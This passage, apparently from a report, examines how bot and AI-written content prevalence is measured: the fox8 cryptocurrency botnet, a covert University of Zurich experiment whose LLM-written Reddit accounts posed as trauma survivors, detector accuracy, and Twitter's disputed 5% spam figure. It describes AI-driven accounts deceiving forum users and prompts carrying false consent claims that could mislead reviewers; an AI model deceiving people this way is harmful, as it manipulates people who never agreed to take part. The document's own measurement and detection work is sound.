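Hays and colleagues took the labels as correct because nobody had better ones, but some may have been wrong. When Stefano Cresci and others tested crowdworkers in 2017, the crowdworkers could identify traditional bots but not newer "social spambots", according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field. These newer bots also deceived people on Twitter. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), which studied two groups of them, found dozens of people who had tried to start a conversation with one of the bots and never got a reply.

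The reference labels for these two groups also came from people, two postgraduate students who knew Twitter well and a third person who settled disagreements. The students probably did better than the crowdworkers because the research team had found the bots as groups. One set of social spambots in cresci-2017, for instance, promoted the same candidate for mayor of Rome. Yang and colleagues note that coordinated accounts often look normal one at a time. This also makes the manual checks of Botometer's flags less reliable, because reviewers mostly looked at single accounts.

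Labellers' politics can bias them too. *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2021) studied how beliefs affect how people see Twitter profiles. Hays and colleagues cite this study and one other as evidence that people are more inclined to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Adding labellers would not fix this if they all leaned the same way, because they would agree on the same wrong labels. A classifier trained on those labels could learn to treat the other side's vocabulary as a sign of automation.

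High agreement between labellers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Some teams also drop accounts their labellers disagree on. This makes a dataset look cleaner but removes the hard cases, which a detector will still have to classify on the platform.

### Accounts that gave themselves away

Language models made bots even harder to label by eye, because a bot no longer has to repeat itself or copy other people's sentences. For a while they also provided a new clue, because some operators posted whatever ChatGPT returned, including its refusals. When asked for something that broke OpenAI's rules, such as harmful content or tailored financial advice, ChatGPT gave a standard refusal in which it called itself an AI language model.

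Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" in posts from October 2022 to April 2023. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts and checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About 76 of these probably belonged to people who were quoting or retweeting ChatGPT, so labelling accounts as bots from the phrase alone would probably be wrong about three times out of four.

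During this check, Yang and Menczer noticed that several of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news, an imitation of a real news outlet's address. They found 1,140 accounts in their search results that had linked to at least one of the three, and called them the fox8 botnet. The accounts followed each other in a dense network, used photos taken from other people's profiles and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. This coordination strongly suggests that one operation ran them, but Yang and Menczer had no access to the operator's records to confirm it.

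An account could enter this dataset only if its model had refused a request, its operator had posted the refusal without reading it, and the account had linked to one of the three sites. Filtering a single phrase out of the posts would have kept the whole botnet out of the dataset. The dataset also lacks botnet accounts whose model never refused a request, because Yang and Menczer looked for links only among accounts found by the phrase search.

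Even among bots run by careless operators, fox8 may account for only about half. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, there were about 2,200 of them, including roughly 1,000 outside fox8. Only 100 accounts were checked, so the number outside fox8 could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,900. A detector's sensitivity on fox8 therefore shows how well it catches one cryptocurrency operation that didn't read its own posts. Sensitivity is probably lower for operators who read theirs.

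### Planted accounts on Reddit

Researchers can avoid guessing which accounts are LLM-driven by running the accounts themselves, as the makers of honey sites for browsing agents do when they send in their own agents. A University of Zurich team did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team created 34 accounts without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit.

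*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unsigned summary, describes how the accounts worked. For each post they answered, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. In one version of the experiment, the models also received a separate model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's posting history. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. The account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

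Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. The researchers gave this figure to forum members, according to a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata as *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The other 13 were still active when the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

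This gives a sensitivity of 62% (21 of 34 accounts). The labels of these accounts are not in doubt, and few other figures in the field have such a firm basis. According to the team, none of the forum's members ever suggested that AI had written the comments.

The 62% needs careful handling because the filters caught the accounts for looking like spam, and Reddit didn't recognise the operation behind them. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, as saying that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that he also said the company hadn't known about the experiment until afterwards.

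The sample is also small. The 95% interval would run from about 44% to 78% even if the 34 accounts were independent, which they were not, because one team ran them all in the same way. The researchers also did not say when each ban came. Removing an account in its first week does far more good than removing it in its fourth month, but both count as a success here. An operator who opens a new account after every ban can also keep posting at the same rate, however high the sensitivity is.

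The most important limitation for a count is that the experiment included no accounts known to be human. Nobody outside Reddit knows how many real people the same filters shadowban, so we can't calculate a specificity to go with the 62%. The Zurich team compared its accounts with the forum's ordinary commenters but could not know whether all of them were people. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* points out that some users in the experiment may themselves have been language models.

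Removed accounts are easily left out of a count. In their announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators listed the 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed others. But heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gave 13 as the total. Counting only the accounts that still exist produces the same undercount, which grows as the platform's filters improve.

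Even here, the definition of a bot caused an argument. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-written comments. The researchers said they hadn't technically broken the rule against bots, because a person had reviewed and posted each comment, and their summary calls the accounts "semi-automated". A model wrote every comment and chose which version to use, so it is reasonable to call the accounts LLM-driven, but a strict definition of a bot could exclude them.

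No member raised an alarm, but the comments look unusual as a group. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. They were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never returned to a discussion. First-person claims of an identity or experience, such as a profession, appeared in 43% of the comments. The comments also appealed to authority more often than human arguments on the forum did, and were more adversarial. A member who read only one or two of them had little chance of noticing these patterns.

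The archive is incomplete. It contains 33 of the 34 accounts the team created and 1,532 of the 1,783 comments the researchers told forum members they had posted.

The experiment will be hard to repeat. Its accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and the people who argued with them had not agreed to take part. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team replied that the study would have been impossible if users had known about it, and that it helped platforms prepare for malicious operators, but later decided not to publish the results. The moderators' objection to the invented traumas seems right, but a platform could measure sensitivity without them by planting accounts that post about a topic such as gardening.

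### What an AI developer can see

The company that runs a language model can see the prompts, which is evidence that neither platforms nor outside researchers have. If a customer asks for 50 replies in the voices of 50 invented people, the company can link the 50 accounts to one operator even if none of them ever posts anything that gives it away. AI developers publish threat reports on some of the operations they catch. Jaidka and Ahmed cite 2024 reporting on operators who used models to generate comments and fake personas, in campaigns that sometimes failed to gain an audience.

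The Zurich experiment illustrates how much such a report could miss. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have seen only the requests sent to their own model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and run it on their own or rented computers without Meta seeing the requests. The released comments aren't labelled by model, so nobody can now work out what share of the 34 accounts' output any one developer could have found.

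The prompts could also have misled a reviewer at an AI company. 404 Media reported that the prompt for inferring a user's age and politics included the claim that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. To a reviewer, this would have looked like an ordinary university study.

A developer's records also show what a model wrote, which can differ from what an account posted. The Zurich accounts posted one of every 16 drafts. Without the platform's help, a developer counting drafts would have overstated the number of comments sixteenfold and might not have known how many accounts there were.

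Threat reports are therefore a good source of confirmed cases but a poor basis for estimating a total, because they cover only operations that one company noticed on its own models and chose to describe. If the number of reported operations doubles in a year, there may have been twice as many, or the company may have looked harder. The advantage of threat reports over fox8 is that a developer can find operators who filter their posts. A detector tested on accounts from both sources would face a wider range of operators than one tested on either alone.

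### TRACE-Bot and its training data

Studies report very high accuracy for recent detectors of LLM-driven accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work from 2019 to 2024. Detection accuracy was above 98% in some studies, while in others up to 29.6% of the bots escaped detection. These results can both be true because the studies tested different detectors on different bots.

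*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.46% accuracy on one dataset and 97.50% on another. Its detector combines the account's profile, the sequence of its tweets, replies and retweets, and the scores that two AI-text detectors give its tweets. One part of the model uses GPT-2, an older language model, to process the profile text, and another part processes the numbers.

The first dataset, Fox8-23, consists of the 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 humans. Yang and Menczer took the humans from four older collections and used tweets gathered years before ChatGPT, to exclude AI-written text. As a result, the bots and the humans come from different periods of Twitter's history. The bots also nearly all belong to one cryptocurrency operation.

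Wang and colleagues trained TRACE-Bot on a random 60% of these accounts, tuned it on another 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. The test accounts therefore came from the same botnet and the same old collections as the training accounts. The paper does not test whether a model trained on one dataset works on the other. Most of the older detectors failed that kind of test.

Its other results suggest that the 2023 criticism applies. When Wang and colleagues removed the tweets and behaviour, leaving only the profile, accuracy on Fox8-23 stayed at 98.46%. On the second dataset it rose from 97.50% to 99%. The AI-text scores alone reached only about 80%. So on these two datasets, the model hardly needs data on what an account posts or when.

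Some of the profile data could reveal when a profile was saved. TRACE-Bot's inputs include the account's creation date and whether location tagging is switched on. In 2019, according to Yang and colleagues, Twitter began reporting that setting as "false" for every account. If the human profiles in Fox8-23 were saved along with their old tweets, some will show location tagging switched on, and none of the bots will. A model could then identify those humans by a change in Twitter's software. Wang and colleagues describe a bot that TRACE-Bot detected with high confidence. Its profile included the hashtags "Web3" and "SBF" (the initials of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried), which few people would have had in a profile in 2018. The paper doesn't report which profile fields mattered most, so this explanation remains a guess, but a four-question decision tree would quickly test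 it.

The second dataset, BotSim-24, has 1,906 bots and 1,000 humans. Its makers produced the bots in a simulation, so they know which accounts are bots, but real operators may not build theirs in the same way. The profile alone is enough to tell the bots from the humans with 99% accuracy, which suggests that the simulated profiles differ from real ones in some consistent way that a real operator need not copy.

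TRACE-Bot would be hard to use to count LLM-driven accounts even if it were as accurate on the rest of the platform. The published rates for Fox8-23 imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of about 228 humans in the test set, or 1.8%. If 1% of a platform's accounts were LLM-driven, it would flag 2.7% of all accounts, and nearly two thirds of those would be people. Because the test included so few humans, the true false positive rate could be between about 0.5% and 4.4%, so the share of accounts flagged in this example could be between 1.5% and 5.3%.

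## Twitter's "fewer than 5%" and the dispute with Elon Musk

Twitter could check account data that outside researchers could not, such as IP addresses and phone numbers. In its annual report for 2021, the company estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022, then tried to withdraw, saying the true share was far higher. Other estimates ranged from 5.3% to 33%.

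Twitter's sample was large enough, although Musk's side attacked its size. There was more room for doubt about the reviewers' labels, which outsiders could not check, and about the choice of which users to count. Most of the rival figures describe different sets of accounts, so they could be true at the same time as Twitter's.

### Who counted as a user

Twitter counted an account as a monetizable daily active user, or mDAU, if it logged in on a given day through Twitter's website, a paid Twitter product, or an app that could show ads. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), which reproduces Musk's countersuit and Twitter's answers, gives an average of 217 million mDAU for the last quarter of 2021 and 238 million for the second quarter of 2022. The definition includes people who read but never tweet. It excludes dormant accounts and, apparently, bots that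 post only through Twitter's programming interface, the usual channel for automated posting.

Twitter counted accounts, so a person with several accounts was counted several times. Twitter acknowledged this in its annual report, and Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* quotes the passage in full. Musk took the figure to be about people. According to *Elon Musk says he won’t budge on Twitter deal* (Taylor, 2022), he doubted whether 95% of users were "real, unique humans" and pointed out that a person who runs 1,000 accounts will still buy only one toaster. Advertisers therefore have good reason to want a count of people, but Twitter had not offered one.

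In April 2022, Twitter corrected a small error in its count of active users, the denominator of the "fewer than 5%" figure. Since 2019, users had been able to link several accounts, and Twitter had counted all of them as active whenever the user took an action on the main one. The correction lowered the count for the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million, too little to noticeably affect the share of fake accounts.

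### How Twitter got its figure

Twitter removed the spam it could recognise before estimating how much remained. Parag Agrawal, then its chief executive, described the process in a series of tweets on 16 May 2022. According to Techdirt's summary, Twitter removed more than half a million suspected spam accounts a day and locked others until their owners proved they were real, for example with a phone number. Twitter stopped counting an account as an mDAU once it had identified the account as spam.

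Twitter then drew 100 mDAU at random each day, or about 9,000 a quarter, and more than one person reviewed each account. The reviewers could see both public tweets and private data. According to SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter’s Many Fake Accounts*, the private data included IP addresses, phone numbers, location and the account's behaviour when active. Twitter averaged the results over the quarter. Its figure therefore estimates how much spam the earlier filters missed on a typical day.

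A daily average can hide a large number of short-lived fake accounts. Suppose the same 95 people log in every day for 90 days. Five fake accounts also log in each day, but the platform removes them overnight and five new ones replace them. On any day, 5% of the active accounts are fake. Over the quarter, 450 of the 545 accounts that logged in, or 83%, are fake.

### The sample was large enough

Musk's countersuit complained that Twitter checked only 100 accounts a day, "less than 0.00005% of daily users". But, as with the hand checks of Botometer's flags, that fraction hardly matters. For a share p and a sample of n accounts, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

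1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a sample of 9,000 accounts and a true share of 5%, the margin of error is 0.45 percentage points. (Techdirt gives a margin of one point, which would be right for a share near 50%.) Sampling error could easily turn a true 5% into 4.6% or 5.4%, but it could not turn 20% into 5%. Twitter's lawyers were right to call the objection to the sample size "an elementary statistical error".

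Musk's own proposal was much less precise. In May 2022 he said his team would check 100 random followers of Twitter's official account, and he invited others to do the same. If five of the 100 were fake, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 11%, which is compatible with both Twitter's figure and twice that figure. The followers of one account are also unlikely to resemble Twitter's daily users.

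A fairer complaint is that "fewer than 5%" is only a ceiling. Musk promoted a chart that plotted this ceiling as though it were the estimate, and implied that a flat 5% for 30 quarters was suspicious. Techdirt guesses that the reviewers were finding 2% to 4%. Twitter reviewed 9,000 accounts a quarter, enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, but investors couldn't have seen that rise because they were given only the ceiling.

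### What the reviewers could have missed

A large sample does not correct wrong labels. Twitter said in its annual report that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher. The report's passage on the estimate did not include the criteria for calling an account false or the reviewers' error rates.

If 20% of mDAU had been fake, as Musk suggested, a quarterly sample would have contained about 1,800 fakes. The reviewers labelled fewer than 450 accounts as fake, so they would have had to miss at least 75% of the fakes while looking at IP addresses and phone numbers. That is hard to believe, but a smaller error is plausible. If the reviewers caught half of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine accounts, they would have reported 5% when the true share was about 8%.

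Private data helps most in catching an operator who runs many accounts from one place. An operator who gave each account its own phone number and internet connection could have fooled all of an account's reviewers in the same way, so their agreement would have been misleading.

The two sides disagree about how much Twitter explained about its review. Musk's countersuit says that at a meeting on 6 May 2022, Twitter's chief executive and chief financial officer could not describe any criteria beyond a reviewer's gut judgement. Twitter denied this and said it had since given Musk the criteria and the reviewers' decisions. At a trial in 2026, the two executives testified that bots had been one of nearly 20 topics at that meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Spam Frustration Was ‘Confusing’ to Ex-Twitter Executives* (2026). Other outsiders could not repeat the review, because Twitter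 could not publish its users' IP addresses.

### Musk's 33%

Musk's analysts ran Botometer on the "firehose", a stream of public activity that Twitter had given them. They concluded that in early July 2022 one third of "visible accounts" may have been false or spam. Twitter replied that the firehose was the wrong data to use because it included many accounts that were not monetizable daily active users (mDAU). Twitter said it also missed most of the accounts that were mDAU, because most users who log in on a given day do nothing visible. Twitter also noted that Botometer had rated Musk's account as a likely bot earlier that year.

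The countersuit then converted the 33% into a "conservative floor" of 10% of mDAU. This calculation assumes that visible accounts made up about 30% of mDAU, that every silent user was genuine, and that the visible bots counted toward mDAU. Bots that posted only through the programming interface probably didn't count, so the true share could have been below 10%.

Under the same assumption about visible accounts, the 33% and the 5% could both have been correct, so the gap between them does not by itself show that Twitter was wrong. Five per cent of 238 million users is about 12 million fake accounts. If all of them tweeted, they would have made up 17% of the 71 million or so visible mDAU. Another 18 million automated accounts outside mDAU would have raised the fake share of all visible accounts to about one third. Nobody has shown that there were 18 million such accounts, and a Botometer count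 without a hand-checked sample is weak evidence for the 33%.

### Estimates from firms and researchers

Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells bot detection, tweeted to Musk on 17 May 2022 that the number he was looking for was 13.7%. Its software scans large numbers of profiles for behaviour that doesn't look human. By the end of the month it was working with Musk's side.

By early July, Cyabra had estimated the share at 11%, and CounterAction, a second firm Musk had hired, had estimated it at 5.3%, according to TechSpot's *The analysts Elon Musk hired to count Twitter bots found fewer*. The figures became public in September, when Twitter's lawyer told the court that they did not support Musk's claim that the share was "wildly higher" than 5%, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022).

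CounterAction had earlier estimated 5.3%, but in a report dated 18 July it put the spam rate among monetizable accounts at between 10% and 14.2%, depending on how it measured the rate. This estimate contradicts Twitter's most directly, because it is supposed to describe the same users. If this estimate was right, Twitter's reviewers missed at least half of the fakes. But CounterAction worked from the firehose, so it had to make some assumption about the users who only read. The firm said that Twitter had refused its requests for more data, which it expected to show an even higher rate.

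SparkToro (2022), a company that sells audience-research software, published its estimate of 19.42% within days of Musk's first tweet about the issue. Together with the analytics tool Followerwonk, it randomly sampled 44,058 public accounts that had tweeted in the previous 90 days, and its model flagged 8,555 of them. SparkToro built the model in 2018 using 35,000 followers bought from three sellers and 50,000 random accounts it treated as genuine. The model relies on signs such as a missing profile picture, few followers and long silences, which also fit many people who rarely use Twitter.

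SparkToro says that the model catches over 65% of spam accounts and "almost never" flags a real one, but doesn't report its specificity. With a sensitivity of 65%, the Rogan–Gladen correction changes 19.42% to 30% if the specificity is 100%, and to about 5% if it is 83%. SparkToro's margin of error of half a percentage point covers only sampling error. The estimate is this uncertain even though SparkToro's sample was almost five times as large as Twitter's quarterly one.

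SparkToro counted harmless bots too, such as one that tweets photos of random restaurants, and said it was not disputing Twitter's claim. Its results for Musk's followers depended heavily on which accounts it included. It judged 70% of his followers unlikely to be authentic, active users, but among those who had tweeted in the past 90 days, it classed only 23% as fake or spam.

Emilio Ferrara's survey average of about 12.5%, drawn mostly from political topics, doesn't contradict Twitter's figure either. Ferrara was going to be Musk's expert witness, although he told the Associated Press, in the article SecurityWeek carried, that he had no real interest in whether Musk owned the platform. Twitter consulted Filippo Menczer, who had worked with Ferrara on the 2017 estimate of 9% to 15%.

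| Estimate | Accounts counted | Method | Publisher's interest | Contradicts Twitter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (Twitter) | mDAU on an average day | Human review of about 9,000 random accounts, with private data | Sold advertisers access to these users | – |
| 33% (Musk's countersuit) | "Visible" accounts in the firehose | Botometer | Wanted to leave the deal | No, different accounts |
| At least 10% (Musk's countersuit) | mDAU | Derived from the 33% | Wanted to leave the deal | Yes, but the conversion is doubtful |
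| 13.7%, later 11% (Cyabra) | Accounts on the platform | Machine learning on behaviour | Sells bot detection; worked with Musk's side from late May | Unclear |
| 5.3% (CounterAction, early July) | All users | Analysis for Musk | Hired by Musk | Hardly |
| 10% to 14.2% (CounterAction, 18 July) | Monetizable accounts | Analysis of the firehose | Hired by Musk | Yes |
| 19.42% (SparkToro) | Public accounts that tweeted within 90 days | Model trained on bought followers | Sells audience research | No, different accounts |
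| About 12.5% (Ferrara's survey) | Mostly accounts tweeting about politics | Average of published studies | Musk's planned expert witness | No, different accounts |

Every party in the table except SparkToro had a direct connection to the dispute, and SparkToro got publicity from it. That is a reason to look at their methods more closely, but even if everyone was honest, much of the disagreement would remain because they counted different populations.

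### What the whistleblower added

In August 2022, a complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, became public, and many news reports treated it as support for Musk. Techdirt's *Twitter Whistleblowing Report Actually Seems To Confirm Twitter’s Legal Argument* quotes the part about bots. Zatko said that in early 2021 he asked the head of site integrity how many spam bots there were, and the answer was "we don't really know". According to the complaint, Twitter could not give even an accurate upper bound on the number across the whole platform, because staff didn't know how to measure it and were too busy reacting to abuse, and because senior managers did not want a proper measurement.

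This is evidence that Twitter had no figure for all its accounts. As Techdirt points out, it is not evidence that the mDAU figure was wrong, and Zatko's description of how Twitter estimated that figure largely matches Agrawal's.

Zatko also argued that Agrawal's reasoning was somewhat circular, because mDAU is roughly Twitter's best attempt at a list of accounts that aren't bots. The estimate itself is not circular, since reviewers could still find spam on the list, but one would expect them to find little after Twitter had excluded the accounts it distrusted. Those excluded accounts could still tweet, reply and annoy people. Zatko wrote that "many millions" of active accounts were outside mDAU and that a typical user came across them. Twitter's 5% figure therefore could not show how many of the accounts that people encounter are bots, which is what Musk seemed to be asking.

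The complaint describes two conflicting financial incentives. Executives' bonuses depended on growth in mDAU, which rewarded them for including doubtful accounts. But bots don't buy anything, so including them would have made Twitter's ads look less effective and might have driven advertisers away. Zatko emphasised the second incentive and thought it discouraged executives from counting bots as mDAU.

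### Two lawsuits and no ruling on the number

Twitter sued Musk in Delaware to make him complete the purchase. The court could have decided the case without estimating the share of bots. Twitter argued that the merger agreement did not mention spam accounts, and that Musk could withdraw over an error in Twitter's securities filings only if the error had a "material adverse effect" on the company. The trial was due to begin on 17 October 2022, but two weeks before that Musk said he would go ahead with the purchase, so no judge ruled on the 5% figure.

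Much of the best evidence has not been made public. Ferrara's analysis and supporting documents, about 350 pages, are in confidential court filings, and he said he could not reveal his conclusions. Analysis Group, a consulting firm that supported Twitter's lawyers, describes its side's experts in *Twitter v. Elon Musk, et al*. Christopher Bail, a professor at Duke University, criticised the manual and AI-based counts by Musk's expert. Matthew Cutts, who used to lead Google's work against web spam, assessed how Twitter identified and counted fake accounts. His assessment would be especially useful because it dealt with how Twitter labelled accounts. Menczer guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

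On 13 May 2022, Musk tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold". On 17 May, he tweeted that the proportion of fake accounts could be much higher than 20%, and that the deal could not proceed until Agrawal proved it was under 5%. Investors who had sold Twitter shares during the dispute later sued Musk for driving down the price. In March 2026, a San Francisco jury found him liable for those two tweets but rejected the claim that he had schemed to mislead investors, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

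In July 2026, the judge upheld the verdict on the 13 May tweet but set aside the verdict on the 17 May tweet because the market had not reacted to it, according to Reuters' *US judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict* (2026). Musk has appealed, as Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reports.

Neither outcome shows how many bots Twitter had. The jurors could find the 13 May tweet false if they believed the deal was never on hold. They also found the 17 May tweet false, but it contained several statements, and the verdict doesn't establish the true share of bots.

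### Why removals are not a prevalence

Platforms also announce how many accounts they have removed, but these counts can be misleading evidence of how many fakes there are. Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, according to Fortune (2018). In May 2022, Agrawal said Twitter was removing more than half a million a day. By August, its lawyers were saying that it typically removed more than a million a day, during or shortly after creation. Spam had not necessarily doubled in three months, because Agrawal may have left out accounts that Twitter stopped during creation.

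Even a consistent count of removals is of little use for estimating prevalence unless we also know how long the fakes survive. If new fakes arrive as fast as the platform removes old ones, the number present at any time is the number removed per day multiplied by their average lifetime in days. The table applies this to a platform with 238 million daily users that removes one million fakes a day, assuming that every fake is active throughout its lifetime.

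| Average lifetime of a fake | Fakes present at any time | Share of daily users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42,000 | 0.02% |
| 12 days | 12 million | 5% |
| 60 days | 60 million | 25% |

Removal counts leave out any fakes that the platform never finds. A rise in removals could mean that operators created more accounts, in which case prevalence may have risen, or that the platform improved its filters, in which case prevalence has probably fallen.

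Facebook's figures show how much the two measures can differ. In the first quarter of 2019, the company disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts, nearly as many as it had monthly users, but estimated that fakes made up only about 5% of its monthly active accounts. It caught most of the disabled accounts within minutes of registration, before they could count as active. Facebook's 5% isn't directly comparable to Twitter's because it is a share of accounts active in a month, so a fake that logs in once a month counts as much as a person who logs in every day.

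There is also now no suitable total to divide X's removals by to get a share. SpaceX, which has absorbed X, reports "supported accounts" in its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. The filing defines one as "a human, bot or similar account" that logged into X or the chatbot Grok, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*. SpaceX reports over 1.3 billion of these accounts across the two products, a total that mixes X's users with Grok's and active bots with people.

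## Estimating AI-written posts on Reddit, Medium and Quora

Botometer and Twitter's reviewers judged accounts, but since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also tried to count AI-written posts by running detectors on the text. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large counts. Its detector flagged 37% of posts on the blogging site Medium in October 2024, about 20% of answers on Quora that autumn, and 2.45% of comments on Reddit in July 2024.

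The Medium and Quora figures are far above the detector's error rate, so most of the flagged posts on those sites are probably AI-written. On Reddit, people probably wrote more than half of the flagged comments without AI.

### Old posts as known human writing

Some text detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable a text is, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are classifiers trained on examples of both. As with accounts, researchers then have to correct the share of posts flagged as AI-written for the detector's errors.

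Specificity is much easier to measure for text than for accounts. Few people had access to a capable language model before ChatGPT, so a detector that flags a post from 2019 as AI-written is almost certainly wrong, even if a scripted bot posted it. Old posts are also plentiful and come from the platform being studied, whereas Botometer's critics had to test it on groups such as politicians and Nobel laureates.

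A detector's false positive rate on one set of texts can be very different on another. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. It then flagged 4.5% of English web pages collected before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector.

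Old posts don't help measure a detector's sensitivity. Nobody has a large sample of published posts known to be AI-written, so researchers generate test texts instead, which can overstate the sensitivity of a detector trained on similar texts. The detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught 90% of the AI-written English texts in their benchmarks, but only 72.5% once they excluded a collection it had partly trained on. Using the 90% figure would have made their estimate about a fifth too low.

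### Reddit: 2.45% flagged, about 1% left

Sun and colleagues collected 1.17 million Medium posts, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments, starting in January 2022. They dropped texts shorter than 150 characters and those that weren't mostly in English. After comparing 14 detectors, they chose a classifier that labelled 97.9% of test texts correctly.

The detector's training data combined public datasets with posts from Reddit, Medium and Quora. Posts from 2018 to 2021 served as human text, and language models produced the AI text by polishing posts or writing new ones. A version trained without the social media text classified only 63% of Reddit texts and 68% of Quora texts correctly.

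The table shows how often the detector flagged text from before ChatGPT and the estimated share of AI-written posts after correcting for these false positives. The last two columns assume that the detector catches 98% of AI-written text, roughly its benchmark performance.

| Platform | Flagged, 2018–21 | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, latest month | AI share, using 2018–21 errors | AI share, using January 2022 errors |
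|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.82% | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 37% | 37% |
| Quora | 1.36% | 2.06% | About 20% (autumn 2024) | 19% | 18% |
| Reddit | 1.70% | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 0.8% | 1.2% |

For Reddit, the choice of baseline changes the estimate by half. Chance doesn't explain the gap between 1.70% and 1.31%, since the first rate comes from 53,321 comments and has a margin of error of about 0.1 points. The two collections may have contained different kinds of comments or different writers.

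An older detector also erred more often on Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic. It flagged 1.9% of their posts as AI-written, compared with 1.5% of other users' posts, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), although a few of the flagged posts may really have been AI-written.

The 2022 baseline is probably better, because it comes from the same collection as the later comments. Using the 1.70% rate for 2022 would give a negative share of AI comments. But the 1.2% estimate still assumes that the error rate stayed the same after 2022. If it rose by 0.4 points, about the difference between the two baselines, the estimate would fall by a third.

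Sun and colleagues report that the flagged share on Reddit nearly doubled, from 1.31% to 2.45%. If the first figure consists entirely of false positives, AI comments rose from almost none to about 1.2% of the total. The flagged share did not clearly grow after the first few months. It had already reached 2.93% in February 2023, and from March 2023 it moved between 1.86% and 2.95%. Adjusted for the 2022 baseline, that range corresponds to an AI share between 0.6% and 1.7%.

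All these estimates could be too low if the detector misses more AI text on Reddit than it did in the benchmark. If it caught only 50% of AI text, the 1.2% estimate would become 2.3%.

### Medium and Quora

Doubling the detector's false positive rate would lower the Medium estimate only slightly, from 37% to 35%. Sensitivity matters more when AI text is this common. If the detector caught only 75% of AI text, the true share would be 48%.

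On Quora, the flagged share peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and then fell by about half. The study's summary gives only the rise to that peak, so readers could easily miss the fall. Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora's own chatbot platform, Poe, caused a temporary surge. People could also have switched to newer models that the detector misses, but that seems less likely because the detector recognised at least 92% of texts from nine models it hadn't trained on, and the flagged share on Medium didn't fall in the same way.

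Words that language models use unusually often, such as "crucial" and "various", became more common on Medium and Quora after ChatGPT's release but stayed rare on Reddit, which is further evidence that AI writing spread less there.

The study also reports that on Medium, authors with at most 1,000 followers had the highest average share of flagged articles, 54%. This figure doesn't describe Medium's less popular authors in general, because the researchers chose these authors from among those whose work the detector had already flagged.

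### Long comments in 51 communities

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied how AI text was spread across Reddit, using 38 million comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 large communities. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training examples. It uses a small language model to compare a text's probability with that of slightly altered versions, on the theory that altering AI-written text makes it noticeably less probable.

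To avoid false positives, they ignored comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left 9 million comments, about a quarter of the total, and flagged only those that scored above 0.99. The flagged share peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and at 6.3% in r/askscience that July. In the discussion communities, such as r/politics, it never rose above 1.3%.

La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative and say that it doesn't give the exact prevalence. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate. A high threshold reduces false positives, but the remaining ones could make up much of a share as low as 1%. The published shares aren't corrected for false positives, although the data include 11 months from before ChatGPT that could have served as a baseline.

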